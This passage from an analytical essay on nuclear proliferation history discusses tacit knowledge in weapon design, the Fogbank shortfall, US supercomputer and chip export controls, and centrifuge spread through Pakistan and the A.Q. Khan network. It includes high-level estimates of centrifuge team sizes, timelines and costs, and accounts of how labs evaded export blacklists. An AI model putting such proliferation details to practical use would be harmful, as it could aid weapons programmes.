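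Gusterson recalls that in 1995 another senior designer compared novices using codes to drunk drivers, because both trust their judgement when they should not. The National Ignition Facility, a huge laser that Livermore built for the stewardship programme, provides some evidence for this worry. Its former director predicted that it would achieve ignition by late 2012, meaning that a fusion experiment would release more energy than the laser put in. That year the Department of Energy complained that the experiments were producing less energy than the codes had predicted, and the laser did not achieve ignition until December 2022. Laser fusion is not a weapon, but the episode is a warning about relying on simulations of conditions that nobody has yet measured.

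Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer and one of the physicists at O'Leary's meeting, proposed replacing old weapons with identical copies of tested designs. Russia's approach was closer to this, whereas the American laboratories let their weapons change as they refurbished them and relied on experts to decide whether the changes mattered. Kidder's approach would avoid many of these judgements, but it assumes that factories can still make identical copies.

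### Fogbank

The United States had this problem with Fogbank, the code name for a material it needed to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, explains that the country had last made Fogbank in the 1980s and had kept few records of the process. Almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left, and the production plant had been dismantled. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, planned to build a new plant and allow two years for relearning the process.

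The first refurbished warhead arrived in September 2008, a year late. The agency spent $69 million on the problem: $22 million on producing Fogbank, $23 million on developing a substitute material, and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant ready during the delay. In the mid-2000s, estimates of the cost of the whole W76 refurbishment ranged from $2.1 billion to $6.2 billion, so the trouble with Fogbank added between 1 and 3 percent.

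News coverage at the time treated the delay as a sign that the government was losing its nuclear expertise. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that the auditors had found bad management, not a lack of technical skill. The dates mostly support the Center. The new plant started about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules, and GAO found that this matched the warhead's delay almost exactly. The agency had also stopped work, for lack of money, at a small pilot plant where its staff could have practised. But the agency would not have needed two years of relearning if it had kept its records and staff, so it had lost knowledge, even if that loss did not cause the whole delay.

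The search for a substitute for Fogbank is a rare example of computing making up for lost expertise. In 2000 the agency considered replacing Fogbank with something cheaper and easier to make. The simulations at Los Alamos were not good enough to prove that the substitute would behave in the same way, and the Navy preferred the material that had worked in nuclear tests. By 2007 the simulations had improved enough for the agency to try again. Better computing had provided an alternative to recovering the lost skill, but this took several years and required laboratories that already understood the warhead.

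Fogbank is therefore moderate evidence that tacit knowledge matters. The United States, which has more nuclear weapons experience than any other country, could not simply restart a process it had once used routinely. But it did recover the process, at a small cost compared with that of the programme. GAO later reported that the W76 refurbishment was complete, but that newer warhead programmes still had trouble allowing enough time for unexpected technical problems.

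### A design on paper and a weapon in service

The Nth Country Experiment and the argument about tacit knowledge conflict less than they first appear to, and Frank saw no contradiction between them. In the same briefings that announced the experiment's success, he criticised the old belief that the secret of the bomb could pass to another country on a few sheets of paper. He said stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but most technical people would find understanding much harder to transfer.

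The experiment is good evidence that a few strong physicists could design a first fission bomb on paper using explicit knowledge, provided someone supplied reliable test results. It is no evidence that they could have built one. The case that tacit knowledge matters is strongest for manufacture, refined designs, and judging whether a weapon will still work after a change, and weakest for a crude bomb whose makers care little about its size or reliability. The plants that produce fissile material also need experienced people, but the experiment did not cover those plants.

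The experimenters' bomb was small enough for an aircraft or a truck but too big for a missile. A programme that needs a missile warhead therefore faces the harder task of designing a smaller weapon. Smaller designs leave less room for error, and experienced designers agree that judgement matters most when that room is small.

The two bodies of evidence disagree about hydrogen bombs. Dobson and Selden thought their fission design was credible without a nuclear test, but saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". MacKenzie suggests that the fusion part of a weapon may need less tacit knowledge than the fission part, partly because the designers seemed more confident about calculating it. But those designers had codes that their laboratories had checked against decades of tests. A new state would have no such record, so Dobson and Selden's caution is the better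 guide to what it would face.

Newcomers would also lack the experienced designers who gave the three physicists their test results and later told them whether the bomb would have worked. A real programme would have to test its weapon, which uses up scarce material and is hard to hide, or trust its own judgement that the design would work. A state might accept the risk of not testing a simple weapon, as the United States did with its uranium bomb.

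The basic design is unlikely to hold up a state making its own fissile material, because a small group could finish it while the production plants were still under construction. Engineering and manufacture could still cause a delay after the material was ready. If a group could buy or steal fissile material, the main remaining technical obstacle would be the skill needed to build a weapon. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that such a group could make a crude weapon with readily available equipment. Selden, who went on to a career in weapon development, thought it was possible, but only for a terrorist group with real technical ability and a lot of resources.

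## Controls on exporting supercomputers

Computing power seldom determined how fast the early hydrogen bomb programmes moved, but from the 1960s the United States refused to sell fast computers to several countries with nuclear ambitions. American officials could see how heavily their own weapons laboratories relied on such machines. According to *The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories*, the two laboratories did much to shape the meaning of "supercomputer", which is whatever machine does arithmetic fastest at a given time. The term was a poor basis for controls because the fastest machine of one decade was commonplace in the next, while the calculations for any given type of bomb became no harder.

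### France and the Control Data machines

The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (April 1964) set out a policy of opposing any new nuclear force outside NATO's control, including France's. The same year, the American firms Control Data and IBM announced computers much faster than the IBM Stretch that French weapon designers already had. The French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) was interested, but Washington refused an export licence in May 1965, according to *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013).

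American officials were unsure how much refusing exports to France would achieve. Rusk, in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, discussed two proposed computer sales in late 1964 and asked whether "the inhibiting effect on the French program" would justify blocking them. He also urged the government to send France 63 kilograms of uranium-235, because refusing it would cause only minor inconvenience. His reasons were partly political, since a 1959 agreement covered the uranium but no similar agreement covered the computers.

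In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the US Treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, reached a compromise that let the CEA's civil side buy American computers but kept its weapons division under embargo. The civil side acquired a Control Data 6600 in 1967 and an IBM 360/91 in 1968. The weapons division still tested its hydrogen bomb in August 1968.

France also tried to build up its own industry, and in 1966 de Gaulle's government launched Plan Calcul to create a national computer manufacturer. The history *Plan Calcul* (2022) places the programme within de Gaulle's Cold War foreign policy and concludes that it ended as a state-run arsenal instead of the industrial business its founders wanted. It did little for weapon designers, since, as Mounier-Kuhn notes, it aimed at medium-sized business computers and its plans for a large one stayed very vague. France kept buying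 abroad, and by 1969 it had 148 large computers, more than any other European country, including seven from Control Data's 6000 series. With so many machines there, the embargo depended largely on French officials keeping weapons work off them.

By 1970 the French wanted more powerful computers to "produce more reliable and effective nuclear weapons", according to an American policy review described in the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*. President Nixon, who was more willing to help France, loosened the limits in March 1971, as the Wilson Center's *National Security Decision Memorandum 103, 'Military Cooperation with France'* (1971) records.

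The next dispute was over a still faster machine, the Control Data 7600. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, told the French in 1974 that he would consider a request sympathetically, and they ordered one through a French affiliate. Meanwhile the American government was advising IBM not to pursue a similar sale, and IBM complained when it found out. When Control Data applied for a licence in July 1975, officials would not approve it, because their only written guidance was the 1964 policy and the 1966 compromise. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, recommended letting France have one advanced computer from whichever American company it chose. They also saw little basis for Fowler's earlier argument that such a sale might breach the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Kissinger rejected the recommendation.

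Kissinger changed his mind within a year, and his 1976 *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* advised approving the export. He expected the 7600 to be particularly useful for designing warheads and testing them underground, but thought the French programme was too advanced for a refusal to stop it, "though it may slow that process somewhat". He didn't estimate the delay, and Ford did not mark a decision on the memorandum. Amouyal (1990), in *The Beginnings of Computing Activities at the Atomic Energy Authority, 1952-1972*, lists a 7600 among the computers that the CEA bought for civil and military research, and says the agency was IBM's largest customer outside the United States for many years.

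### India's Cray and its own PARAM

In the 1980s India wanted a Cray, then the leading make of supercomputer, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. India had already exploded a fission device in 1974, so refusing the computer could not prevent a first bomb, but American officials worried that it could help India develop hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles. In 1987 the Reagan administration approved a smaller model for weather forecasting in Delhi.

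The sale came with strict conditions. The Wisconsin Academy Review's *Designing the Third World Bomb* (1990) explains that the machine ran a single program to forecast monsoons and received only one kind of data, so an auditor could easily spot anything else. Nobody could run a university computer that way, because its users need to run many different programs. Cray's later attempt to sell a machine to India failed in the early 1990s.

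By then India had an alternative. In 1988 the government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing in Pune, which completed PARAM 8000 in 1991. Its designers connected many transputers, commercial chips from the British firm Inmos, to work on parts of a problem at the same time. A later version, PARAM 10000, used processors from the American company Sun, so India still relied on imported chips even though it could build its own supercomputers.

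Gary Milhollin directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a Washington research group that campaigned for the controls. In a news report reproduced by Cray History, he said the fact that India had to build its own machine "vindicates our policy". He was judging the policy by the trouble it caused India. The refusal did cause trouble, but it also gave India a reason to train its own computer designers, which made later refusals less effective.

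In May 1998 India announced five nuclear tests, one of them of a thermonuclear device. Foreign seismologists estimated a lower explosive power than India claimed, and in 2009 K. Santhanam, who had helped to run the tests, said that the thermonuclear device had fallen short. Other Indian officials denied this. More than a decade of restrictions on computers had evidently not stopped India from designing such a device. It is uncertain how well the design worked and whether a Cray supercomputer would have improved it.

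It is also unclear whether PARAM contributed anything. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which designs India's weapons, had built its own parallel computer. After the first tests, the government said the results would help its scientists develop a sound ability to simulate weapons, implying that its computers had lacked test data.

### Thresholds, tiers and clusters

Controls on computers for communist countries had relied on numerical limits since at least the 1970s. A presidential decision recorded in the CIA's *U. S. Policy on the Export of Computers to Communist Countries* raised one limit from 8 million to 32 million bits of data processed per second. Officials decided on larger machines case by case. The Carter administration refused to let Control Data sell a Cyber 76 to Moscow, partly because, as Time reported, an earlier model was central to American defence systems. In August 1990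 the US government allowed Control Data to sell the Soviet Union six mainframes for $32 million to study the safety of civil reactors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets* (1990).

The rules for would-be nuclear states began in 1984, when the United States and Japan, then the only suppliers of supercomputers, agreed not to sell them to developing countries that had rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agreement covered machines capable of at least 100 megaflops, or 100 million arithmetical operations a second. By 1990 the US Commerce Department wanted to raise the limit to several hundred megaflops, while Japan wanted to keep it at 100. The 100-megaflop limit was already about three times the top speed of the Control Data 7600, so the agreement did not count that machine as a supercomputer, although the US government had hesitated to sell it to French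 weapon designers in 1976.

In the 1990s the United States measured a computer's speed in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), which officials calculated from its specifications. In October 1995 President Clinton sorted countries into four tiers for export controls.

| Tier | Examples | Licence needed above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada | No limit |
| 2 | South Korea, Poland, most of Latin America | 10,000 MTOPS |
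| 3 | India, Pakistan, Israel, China, Russia | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea | Almost total ban |

Congress found the scheme too loose, and from late 1997 it required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS to a country in tier 3. It also required officials to check afterwards where the computer was. But the limits soon applied to ordinary products. In 1999 Apple advertised its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a machine that the government classed as a weapon. The government raised the limit for tier 3 repeatedly, and by 2002 it was 190,000 MTOPS.

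Regulators had two problems. First, manufacturers were making single processors faster every year for a market far larger than the one for supercomputers, so a limit that covered only unusual machines when officials set it would cover office servers a few years later. Second, buyers could combine slower machines. In 1994 researchers working for NASA connected 16 ordinary computers with standard network equipment and free software to make a cluster called Beowulf. A foreign laboratory could do the same with computers that needed no licence. A cluster is slower than a single supercomputer at problems whose parts must constantly exchange data, but programmers can often rearrange the work to reduce the exchange.

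By 2001 a $700 desktop computer was at least as powerful as a supercomputer of the late 1980s. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a measure better suited to machines with many processors, but the change could not limit access to chips that were already widely available.

### American machines in Russian weapons laboratories

Russia differed from other buyers because it already had thousands of warheads and the results of more than 700 nuclear tests. Its laboratories wanted faster computers to maintain those warheads without further tests.

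In the mid-1990s the American manufacturer Convex applied to sell computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories. According to *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs*, an article in the Wisconsin Project's newsletter, the Risk Report, a New York Times editorial revealed the applications in February 1996. IBM apparently learned of Convex's plans from the editorial, and soon applied to sell a machine of its own. Convex offered to accept a security plan, but in May it withdrew two applications and redirected one computer from the Chelyabinsk weapons laboratory to an institute in Moscow. One of the machines ran at 1,870 MTOPS, just under the new limit for military buyers in tier 3 countries. It still needed a licence, because American rules require one for any item, however slow, that the seller knows is for nuclear weapons work.

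The US government refused sales to Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories, but the laboratories obtained American computers anyway. Viktor Mikhailov, the Russian atomic energy minister, announced this in January 1997. Silicon Graphics had sold four computers to Chelyabinsk-70, and IBM computers had reached Arzamas-16, the other main design laboratory, through a reseller. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid a fine of $8.5 million. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty in 2003.

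### Did proliferators need supercomputers?

The Wisconsin Project's article in the *Wisconsin Academy Review* argued that a supercomputer would help a country make smaller, more efficient warheads with few tests, and missiles to carry them, though it accepted that a country could build a fission bomb without one. Its best evidence came from the Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories. The department estimated that designers needed about 180 physical tests for the high-explosive part of a weapon in 1955, but fewer than five by 1990. It had also used a Cray supercomputer to correctly calculate the power of the Manhattan Project's bomb in 20 minutes.

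These figures come from designers who already had well-tested programs, which a newcomer would not have received with a Cray. The department also had an interest in stressing the value of its own computers. Even so, the drop from 180 tests to five is large, and those tests were of the explosive part, which a newcomer could study without a nuclear explosion. A country with competent physicists could have achieved some of the same reduction.

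The article's second argument against the proposed sales to Brazil, Israel and India was that nobody could police a shared computer. The buyers would include universities and an aircraft maker. Airflow around an aircraft and around a missile involves basically the same calculations, and research on fusion energy can use the same programs as work on hydrogen bombs. Inspectors would therefore have had to understand each user's purpose as well as the program. Remote access was a further weakness, because it let people use a supercomputer without importing one. According to the article, a congressional investigation in 1988 found that two Israelis had used a Los Alamos Cray by telephone line from an American technician's garage, to work on how to detonate a nuclear weapon.

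Jack Worlton, a computing specialist who had worked at Los Alamos, disputed the case for controls in a 1990 paper on "myths" about high-performance computers and nuclear weapons. He pointed out that the United States had designed its earlier weapons, including hydrogen bombs, on machines far slower than those it was refusing to export. In 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment took much the same view of first fission weapons.

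Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart instead looked for a workable limit in *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 study for the government. They argued that controls make sense only if some important military task needs more speed than foreign buyers can easily get. They judged that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS could no longer be controlled because they were small, widespread and easy to upgrade after sale. The Clinton administration relied heavily on this study when it drew up the four tiers.

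GAO disagreed with parts of both cases. In 1998 it criticised the study for giving too little evidence that the machines were beyond control and for not assessing what particular countries could do with them. It found that American companies still dominated the market and that countries such as China and India could not make comparable machines. In 2000 it called the existing controls ineffective because they applied to individual machines and buyers could build clusters. The findings are compatible because the United States could still have restricted large single machines in 1998, but by 2000 that was a poor way to restrict computing power.

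Much of the disagreement disappears once the type of weapon is specified. Both sides agreed that a first fission bomb did not require a supercomputer. For a compact missile warhead, faster computing can reduce the number of experiments and the amount of wasted material, so refusing to export a supercomputer could delay development. The case for controls was strongest for a state that wanted hydrogen bombs but could not risk being seen testing them. A 1987 Pentagon-sponsored study quoted in the article found that Israeli scientists were developing programs for hydrogen bombs but did "not yet have the capability to carry out the necessary calculations".

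The five states that built hydrogen bombs by 1968 used slower computers than Israel could have bought in 1987, but all of them carried out nuclear tests. A state that doesn't test needs more from its calculations and has less data to check them against. Faster computers help only with the first problem. Since about 2000, any state has been able to buy computers as fast as those the United States used to design its last Cold War weapons, so hardware is very unlikely to be what stops a state from producing a design of that kind. Good programs, test data and people who know when to distrust a result are harder to obtain.

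### Chips for China

Since the 2010s the controls have focused on China, which has already carried out 45 nuclear tests, so the concern is vertical proliferation. In February 2015 the Commerce Department restricted sales to four Chinese supercomputing centres, saying it believed their Tianhe computers were used for "nuclear explosive activities". Intel could no longer supply chips to upgrade Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world. In June 2016 China introduced a faster computer, Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese processors. That project had begun before the ban, but the ban gave China more reason to continue with its own chips.

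The much wider controls of October 2022 covered advanced chips, the equipment to make them, and parts for any Chinese supercomputer of at least 100 petaflops. That threshold is a billion times the limit in the agreement with Japan. The Commerce Department cited weapons of mass destruction as one reason for the controls, along with faster military decisions, autonomous weapons and surveillance. The supercomputer rule is the most relevant to nuclear work, because it counts high-precision arithmetic, which weapon simulations use. The limits on individual chips mainly target AI, which can use less precise arithmetic.

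China's main weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, has been on an American blacklist since 1997. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2023 that it had nevertheless bought Intel and Nvidia chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years, mostly through resellers in China. Many of the chips were common models for data centres and personal computers. The newspaper also found that at least 34 of the academy's research papers from the previous decade mentioned using American chips, and outside experts thought at least seven could be relevant to maintaining nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that the academy got around the blacklist, but it does not show how much the chips improved any weapon.

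The Biden administration tightened the chip limits in 2023, and in January 2025 it issued a rule that again divided the world into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw that rule before it took effect. In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its policy on some chips for China, including Nvidia's H200. It had presumed that it would refuse a licence, but now agreed to consider applications case by case, provided that independent testers in the United States examined the chips and the buyers did not use them for military purposes. The stricter policy still applied to more powerful chips, and the weapons academy stayed on the blacklist.

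## Centrifuges, Pakistan and the A.Q. Khan network

The oldest nuclear export controls cover equipment for making fissile material, on the assumption that a state which cannot buy the equipment will struggle to make the material. That was reasonable when enrichment required a plant on the scale of Oak Ridge, but gas centrifuges need far smaller plants. Every state that has sought nuclear weapons since 1975 has at least considered centrifuges, and Pakistan used them to enrich the uranium for its first bomb. If a few dozen people can build a centrifuge plant, then states that lack fissile material lack it partly because they lack expertise. The best evidence on this comes from Pakistan's programme and from the network through which one of its leaders, the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer (A.Q.) Khan, sold centrifuge technology to other states.

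### Smaller plants with fewer outward signs

The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. This comparison comes from an article by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which Milan (2025) quotes in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*. It slightly overstates the centrifuge's advantage, because Oak Ridge was built to produce much more than one bomb's worth of uranium a year. But a 1960 study for the US Atomic Energy Commission, published by the National Security Archive, also found a huge difference,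 estimating that a small centrifuge plant would need four megawatts, compared with hundreds or even thousands for gaseous diffusion.

Plants this small are also hard for other governments to notice. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States didn't learn of it until Russia disclosed it 34 years later. In 1964, American analysts said confidently that China had no centrifuge technology, although China had been working on it for three years. Both examples are from Kemp's chapter in *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), edited by Henry Sokolski.

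The Soviet machine was largely the work of captured German and Austrian scientists, who still knew the design when they went home in 1956. One of them, Gernot Zippe, reproduced it for the Americans at the University of Virginia. In 1960 Secretary of State Christian Herter and Atomic Energy Commission chairman John McCone set out to place European centrifuge research under secrecy and export controls, according to the National Security Archive. Kemp thinks they were too late, because the US government had already published most of the basic information. Within a decade nine countries had successful centrifuge programmes.

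### Two years and fifteen people

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concludes that nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the research covered 21 programmes and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. In his chapter in Sokolski's volume, he counts 20 countries, of which 17 began with small, simple machines and 14 succeeded without foreign assistance.

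The unaided programmes whose dates Kemp could establish took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to develop a centrifuge ready for mass production. The American and British teams of 1960 did it in about 15 months with no more than 15 technical staff each. Australia was the slowest, at almost six years, but its team started with three people and never had more than six. The total labour therefore did not differ much, with the Americans using at most 19 person-years and the Australians between 18 and 36.

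Kemp accepts that building and running a whole plant takes more people than designing the machine, but considers that work technically easier. The British hired unskilled workers to make parts for their first pilot plant. He concludes that technology stopped being a real obstacle in the 1970s and 1980s, and that governments should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons. Italy, Sweden and others developed centrifuges but never built a bomb.

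He does not want to abolish export controls. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he thinks they still limit the spread of high-performance centrifuges and other routes to fissile material. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, adds in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that controls make the work harder by forcing states to develop the technology themselves.

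Kemp's fastest cases are less impressive than they look, because both teams built on earlier work. The Americans worked from a machine that Zippe had already got running in Virginia, and the United States passed the technology to Britain in 1960. The 15 months measure how quickly competent engineers could develop a design that someone else had proved. That is still relevant, because every later state has known that the machine works.

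The sample is also biased towards success, because it would omit any country that secretly tried to develop a centrifuge, failed and never disclosed the attempt. Many of the countries in it, such as West Germany, Japan and Sweden, had strong industries, so the average is a doubtful guide to what a poor country could do.

Union Carbide, a contractor to the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote two studies that were secret at the time. Like Kemp, the company concluded that many countries could build a centrifuge plant for weapons, but it expected this to take much longer. The table gives its estimates in years, as the National Security Archive reports them.

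| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of American work | 1964, with some knowledge of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany or Sweden | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Intermediate, such as Israel or Brazil | 6.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Non-industrial, such as Cuba or Egypt | 8, with outside help | Could not do it alone | 9, with advisers and imported equipment |

Kemp's average covers the time until the centrifuge is ready for mass production, while Union Carbide's studies estimated the time until the country could produce highly enriched uranium. Union Carbide's own engineers were the American team that developed the machine in 15 months, so the company must have expected the plant to take up most of the time. It identified getting large numbers of machines to work together as an important part of the job. It also lengthened its estimate in 1964, after its team had succeeded.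 The reasons are not public, because censors have removed much of the second study.

According to the estimates, some knowledge of American work would save an industrial country three years and an intermediate country two. A non-industrial country would also need advisers and imported equipment, so written information alone would not be enough.

### Pakistan's stolen designs

Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, the enrichment company owned by British, Dutch and West German partners. In the mid-1970s he took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, along with a list of about 100 companies that supplied parts and materials. Christopher Clary wrote in a 2004 article for the Acronym Institute that the list may have been more important than the designs.

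Khan took over Pakistan's existing centrifuge project in the summer of 1976, as Ahmed recounts in *Pakistan's Pathway to the Bomb*. The project's engineers had planned to build a simpler machine, but they switched to the Urenco design Khan had stolen. That design was advanced and hard to make, and Urenco had given it up before he stole it. The drawings were incomplete and partly wrong. They also didn't explain the designers' choices, so the Pakistanis could not easily tell which features they could change.

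Kemp estimates that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, three times the average for countries that developed a simpler machine alone. Relying partly on the programme's former head and its chief scientist, Kemp reports that the engineers had to make compromises that cancelled out the advantages of the advanced design. The finished machine performed worse than those that independent programmes usually built. Khan, by contrast, said that Pakistan had working prototypes within two years and was going "at full speed" on its plant at Kahuta. The two accounts can both be true, since a working prototype is far from a machine that a factory can make by the thousand. But Khan had a reputation to protect, and rivalries within the programme gave other insiders reasons to belittle him.

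Pakistan also lacked the factories to make many of the parts, so it imported them and had help from Canadian, Dutch, Swiss, British and especially German engineers. The United States and its allies found out early and tried to block the purchases. The National Security Archive calls this "a half-hearted effort", because the United States had Cold War reasons not to press Pakistan too hard. The effort delayed the programme but did not stop it.

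By about 1983, some seven years after Khan took charge, Pakistan could probably enrich enough uranium for one bomb every two years. This was slower than Kemp's average, even allowing a year or more for building the plant, but in line with Union Carbide's estimate of seven years for an intermediate country that knew something of existing machines.

A.Q. Khan's laboratory was only one part of the Pakistani effort. The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, under Munir Ahmad Khan, concentrated on plutonium and competed bitterly with it. The Arms Control Association's review of Feroz Khan's history *Eating Grass* describes how the two organisations fought over which would lead the 1998 nuclear tests. According to the defence publication Quwa, Ahmed argues that Pakistan built its whole system for producing nuclear fuel largely by itself, and that foreign accounts have reduced four decades of work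 to A.Q. Khan and the centrifuge.

### The sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea

Khan later turned from buying to selling. According to the Arms Control Association, his network helped Iran from the late 1980s until at least the mid-1990s, and Libya from the early 1990s until perhaps 2002. Both countries received centrifuge technology, and Libya also received a nuclear weapon design. North Korea received designs, parts and complete centrifuges, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2010). Khan also made offers to Iraq and Syria.

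The extent of the Pakistani government's involvement is still disputed. The government denies authorising the sales. Khan said at different times that he had permission and that the network had acted without him, and neither side has produced proof. David Albright, a specialist on the network, thinks the evidence supports something in between. The Carnegie Endowment's *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005) warned that nobody outside knew exactly what Khan had done, let alone when, so dates for the sales are approximate.

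American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. They tracked a shipment of centrifuge parts from the factory and, in 2003, had the German-owned ship carrying it, the *BBC China*, stopped on its way to Libya. The network collapsed soon afterwards.

### Montgomery's four stages

In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, argues the opposite of the usual account, which is that Khan made it easier for states to get nuclear weapons. Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages and finds that Khan's customers had trouble at every stage. He also applies the four stages to newer technologies such as AI.

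| Stage | What happens | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | New users get access to the technology | The plans were incomplete and some of the parts were used or broken |
| Adoption | They put it into production | They lacked trained staff, supporting industries and the designers' tacit knowledge |
| Integration | They reorganise their programme around it | Management was poor, and they were slow to make their own parts |
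| Stabilisation | Other states try to contain or reverse the spread | Intelligence services followed the purchases, and governments tightened export controls |

Khan said that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". Because the buyers could not make the parts, they kept having to order them abroad. They were all building versions of the same machine and ordered the same things, so anyone who understood one programme could recognise the others. Western governments used what they learned to intercept shipments, to bargain, and later to sabotage Iran's plant. Montgomery calls the result "a nonproliferation success".

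He had made part of this argument in *Ringing In Proliferation* (2005). He found that Iran, North Korea and Libya had not managed to cut their development times significantly, and recommended that governments concentrate on suppliers such as Pakistan because the buyers depended on them.

### Would the buyers have done better alone?

Kemp agrees with Montgomery that Khan's help was often worth little and sometimes did harm. He points out that Iran, Libya and Pakistan all had centrifuge projects before they received stolen designs. Iran's first production centrifuge did only a quarter to two-fifths of the work it was designed to do, so it performed about as well as one that a German company had offered for sale in 1959.

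The buyers are hard to compare with the countries that worked alone because the two groups were different kinds of country. Montgomery notes that states that ask for help are often the least able to use it. If Iran and Libya bought designs because they doubted their own engineers, and the doubts were justified, they would have been slow without Khan too. We can use the two-year average to estimate how long Sweden or Japan might need, but not how long Libya would have needed.

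The argument is most convincing for Pakistan, which knew of a simpler machine, had engineers to work on it, and was organised enough to finish a much harder one. Pakistan might well have saved a year or two, but it would still have needed a plant and many imported parts, which Khan's list of suppliers presumably helped it get sooner. For Iran, the argument is plausible but unproven. It fails for Libya because the country could not sustain a stable development effort. Kemp describes Libya's programme as unsuccessful both before and after Khan's assistance.

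Kemp does name two countries, South Africa and Iraq, where foreign help was sound and came early enough to make a difference. In both cases the help came from experienced German engineers who worked directly with the programmes. Drawings could speed a programme up when the right people were also involved, but did the buyers little good on their own. This fits Montgomery's emphasis on tacit knowledge better than it fits his broader conclusion about diffusion.

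Montgomery and Kemp draw different policy lessons from much the same evidence. Montgomery thinks that controls and monitoring worked, and Kemp thinks they did so because the buyers chose to depend on a network that intelligence services were already watching. Libya's centrifuge programme went undetected for about 16 years, and even then the United States knew mostly about its dealings with Khan. If states decide that black markets are dangerous and rely on their own engineers instead, intelligence services will have no such dealings to track. Kemp is probably right about this for countries with capable engineers. Less capable countries have little choice but to buy, and Montgomery's account holds for them.

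Governments also do not always act on evidence of nuclear trafficking. Western governments knew about Pakistan's purchases in the 1970s, but Pakistan still got its bomb. Those governments let Khan's network run until they judged it too dangerous, by which time it had been selling for about 15 years.

### North Korea

North Korea is the difficult case for Montgomery's argument because it bought from Khan and succeeded. It chose the better of the two Pakistani designs and moved quickly to make the parts at home, probably by 2009. Montgomery replies that the first North Korean test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan did not speed up the first bomb. He also argues that one of North Korea's purchases abroad revealed the programme, and that governments could have constrained it if they had handled the intelligence better.

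The first reply is correct but incomplete. Khan's help did not make North Korea a nuclear state, but it probably enlarged the country's arsenal, as Montgomery concedes. The plutonium programme could supply less than one weapon a year. Centrifuges gave the country a second source of fissile material that is easier to expand and harder to find. The network may therefore have done little for horizontal proliferation here but a good deal for vertical proliferation, so "success" overstates the overall result.

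The second reply is weaker, partly because tracking purchases is much less useful against a country that stops buying. American analysts suspected for years that North Korea had a centrifuge programme, because of its visits to Pakistan and purchases of centrifuge materials, but they could not confirm that this was more than curiosity until North Korea revealed a plant. Analysts have since identified a probable second site, at Kangson, and Kemp thought there were strong reasons to suspect others.

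North Korea's case supports Montgomery's view of what a buyer needs. It had been running a reactor and extracting plutonium for years, so it had the trained people and organisation that Libya lacked. Even so, it took perhaps a decade from Khan's first help, in the 1990s, to making its own centrifuges. Nobody can say whether it would have been faster or slower without him, because there is no record of how far North Korea had got by itself.

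### Knowledge, manufacturing and interference

Outside the Soviet Union, a lack of knowledge held back development of the basic centrifuge until word of the Soviet design spread in the late 1950s. After that, a small team could usually develop its own centrifuge, but the judgement to choose a design that suited the country's abilities remained scarce. Documents had led Pakistan to choose an unsuitable design, so more documents would not have corrected the mistake.

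For the states that came later, manufacturing was the longer job. Pakistan, Iran and Libya all had drawings years before they could make reliable machines in quantity, and Union Carbide expected building the plant to take much longer than developing the machine. Manufacturing also depended partly on expertise. A state can buy or build factories, but workers still have to learn to make thousands of parts to the same standard, and managers have to notice when they don't. Kemp told MIT News that the hard part left for a state is knowing how to run a research and development programme. Khan did not supply that knowledge, and money and equipment do not provide it either.

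Outside interference never stopped a state that could make its own centrifuge parts. It only delayed Pakistan, and it had no recorded effect on the Soviet or Chinese programmes, which foreign governments did not know about. It did end Libya's programme, which had bought almost everything it had.

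## Why South Africa succeeded and Iraq and Libya failed

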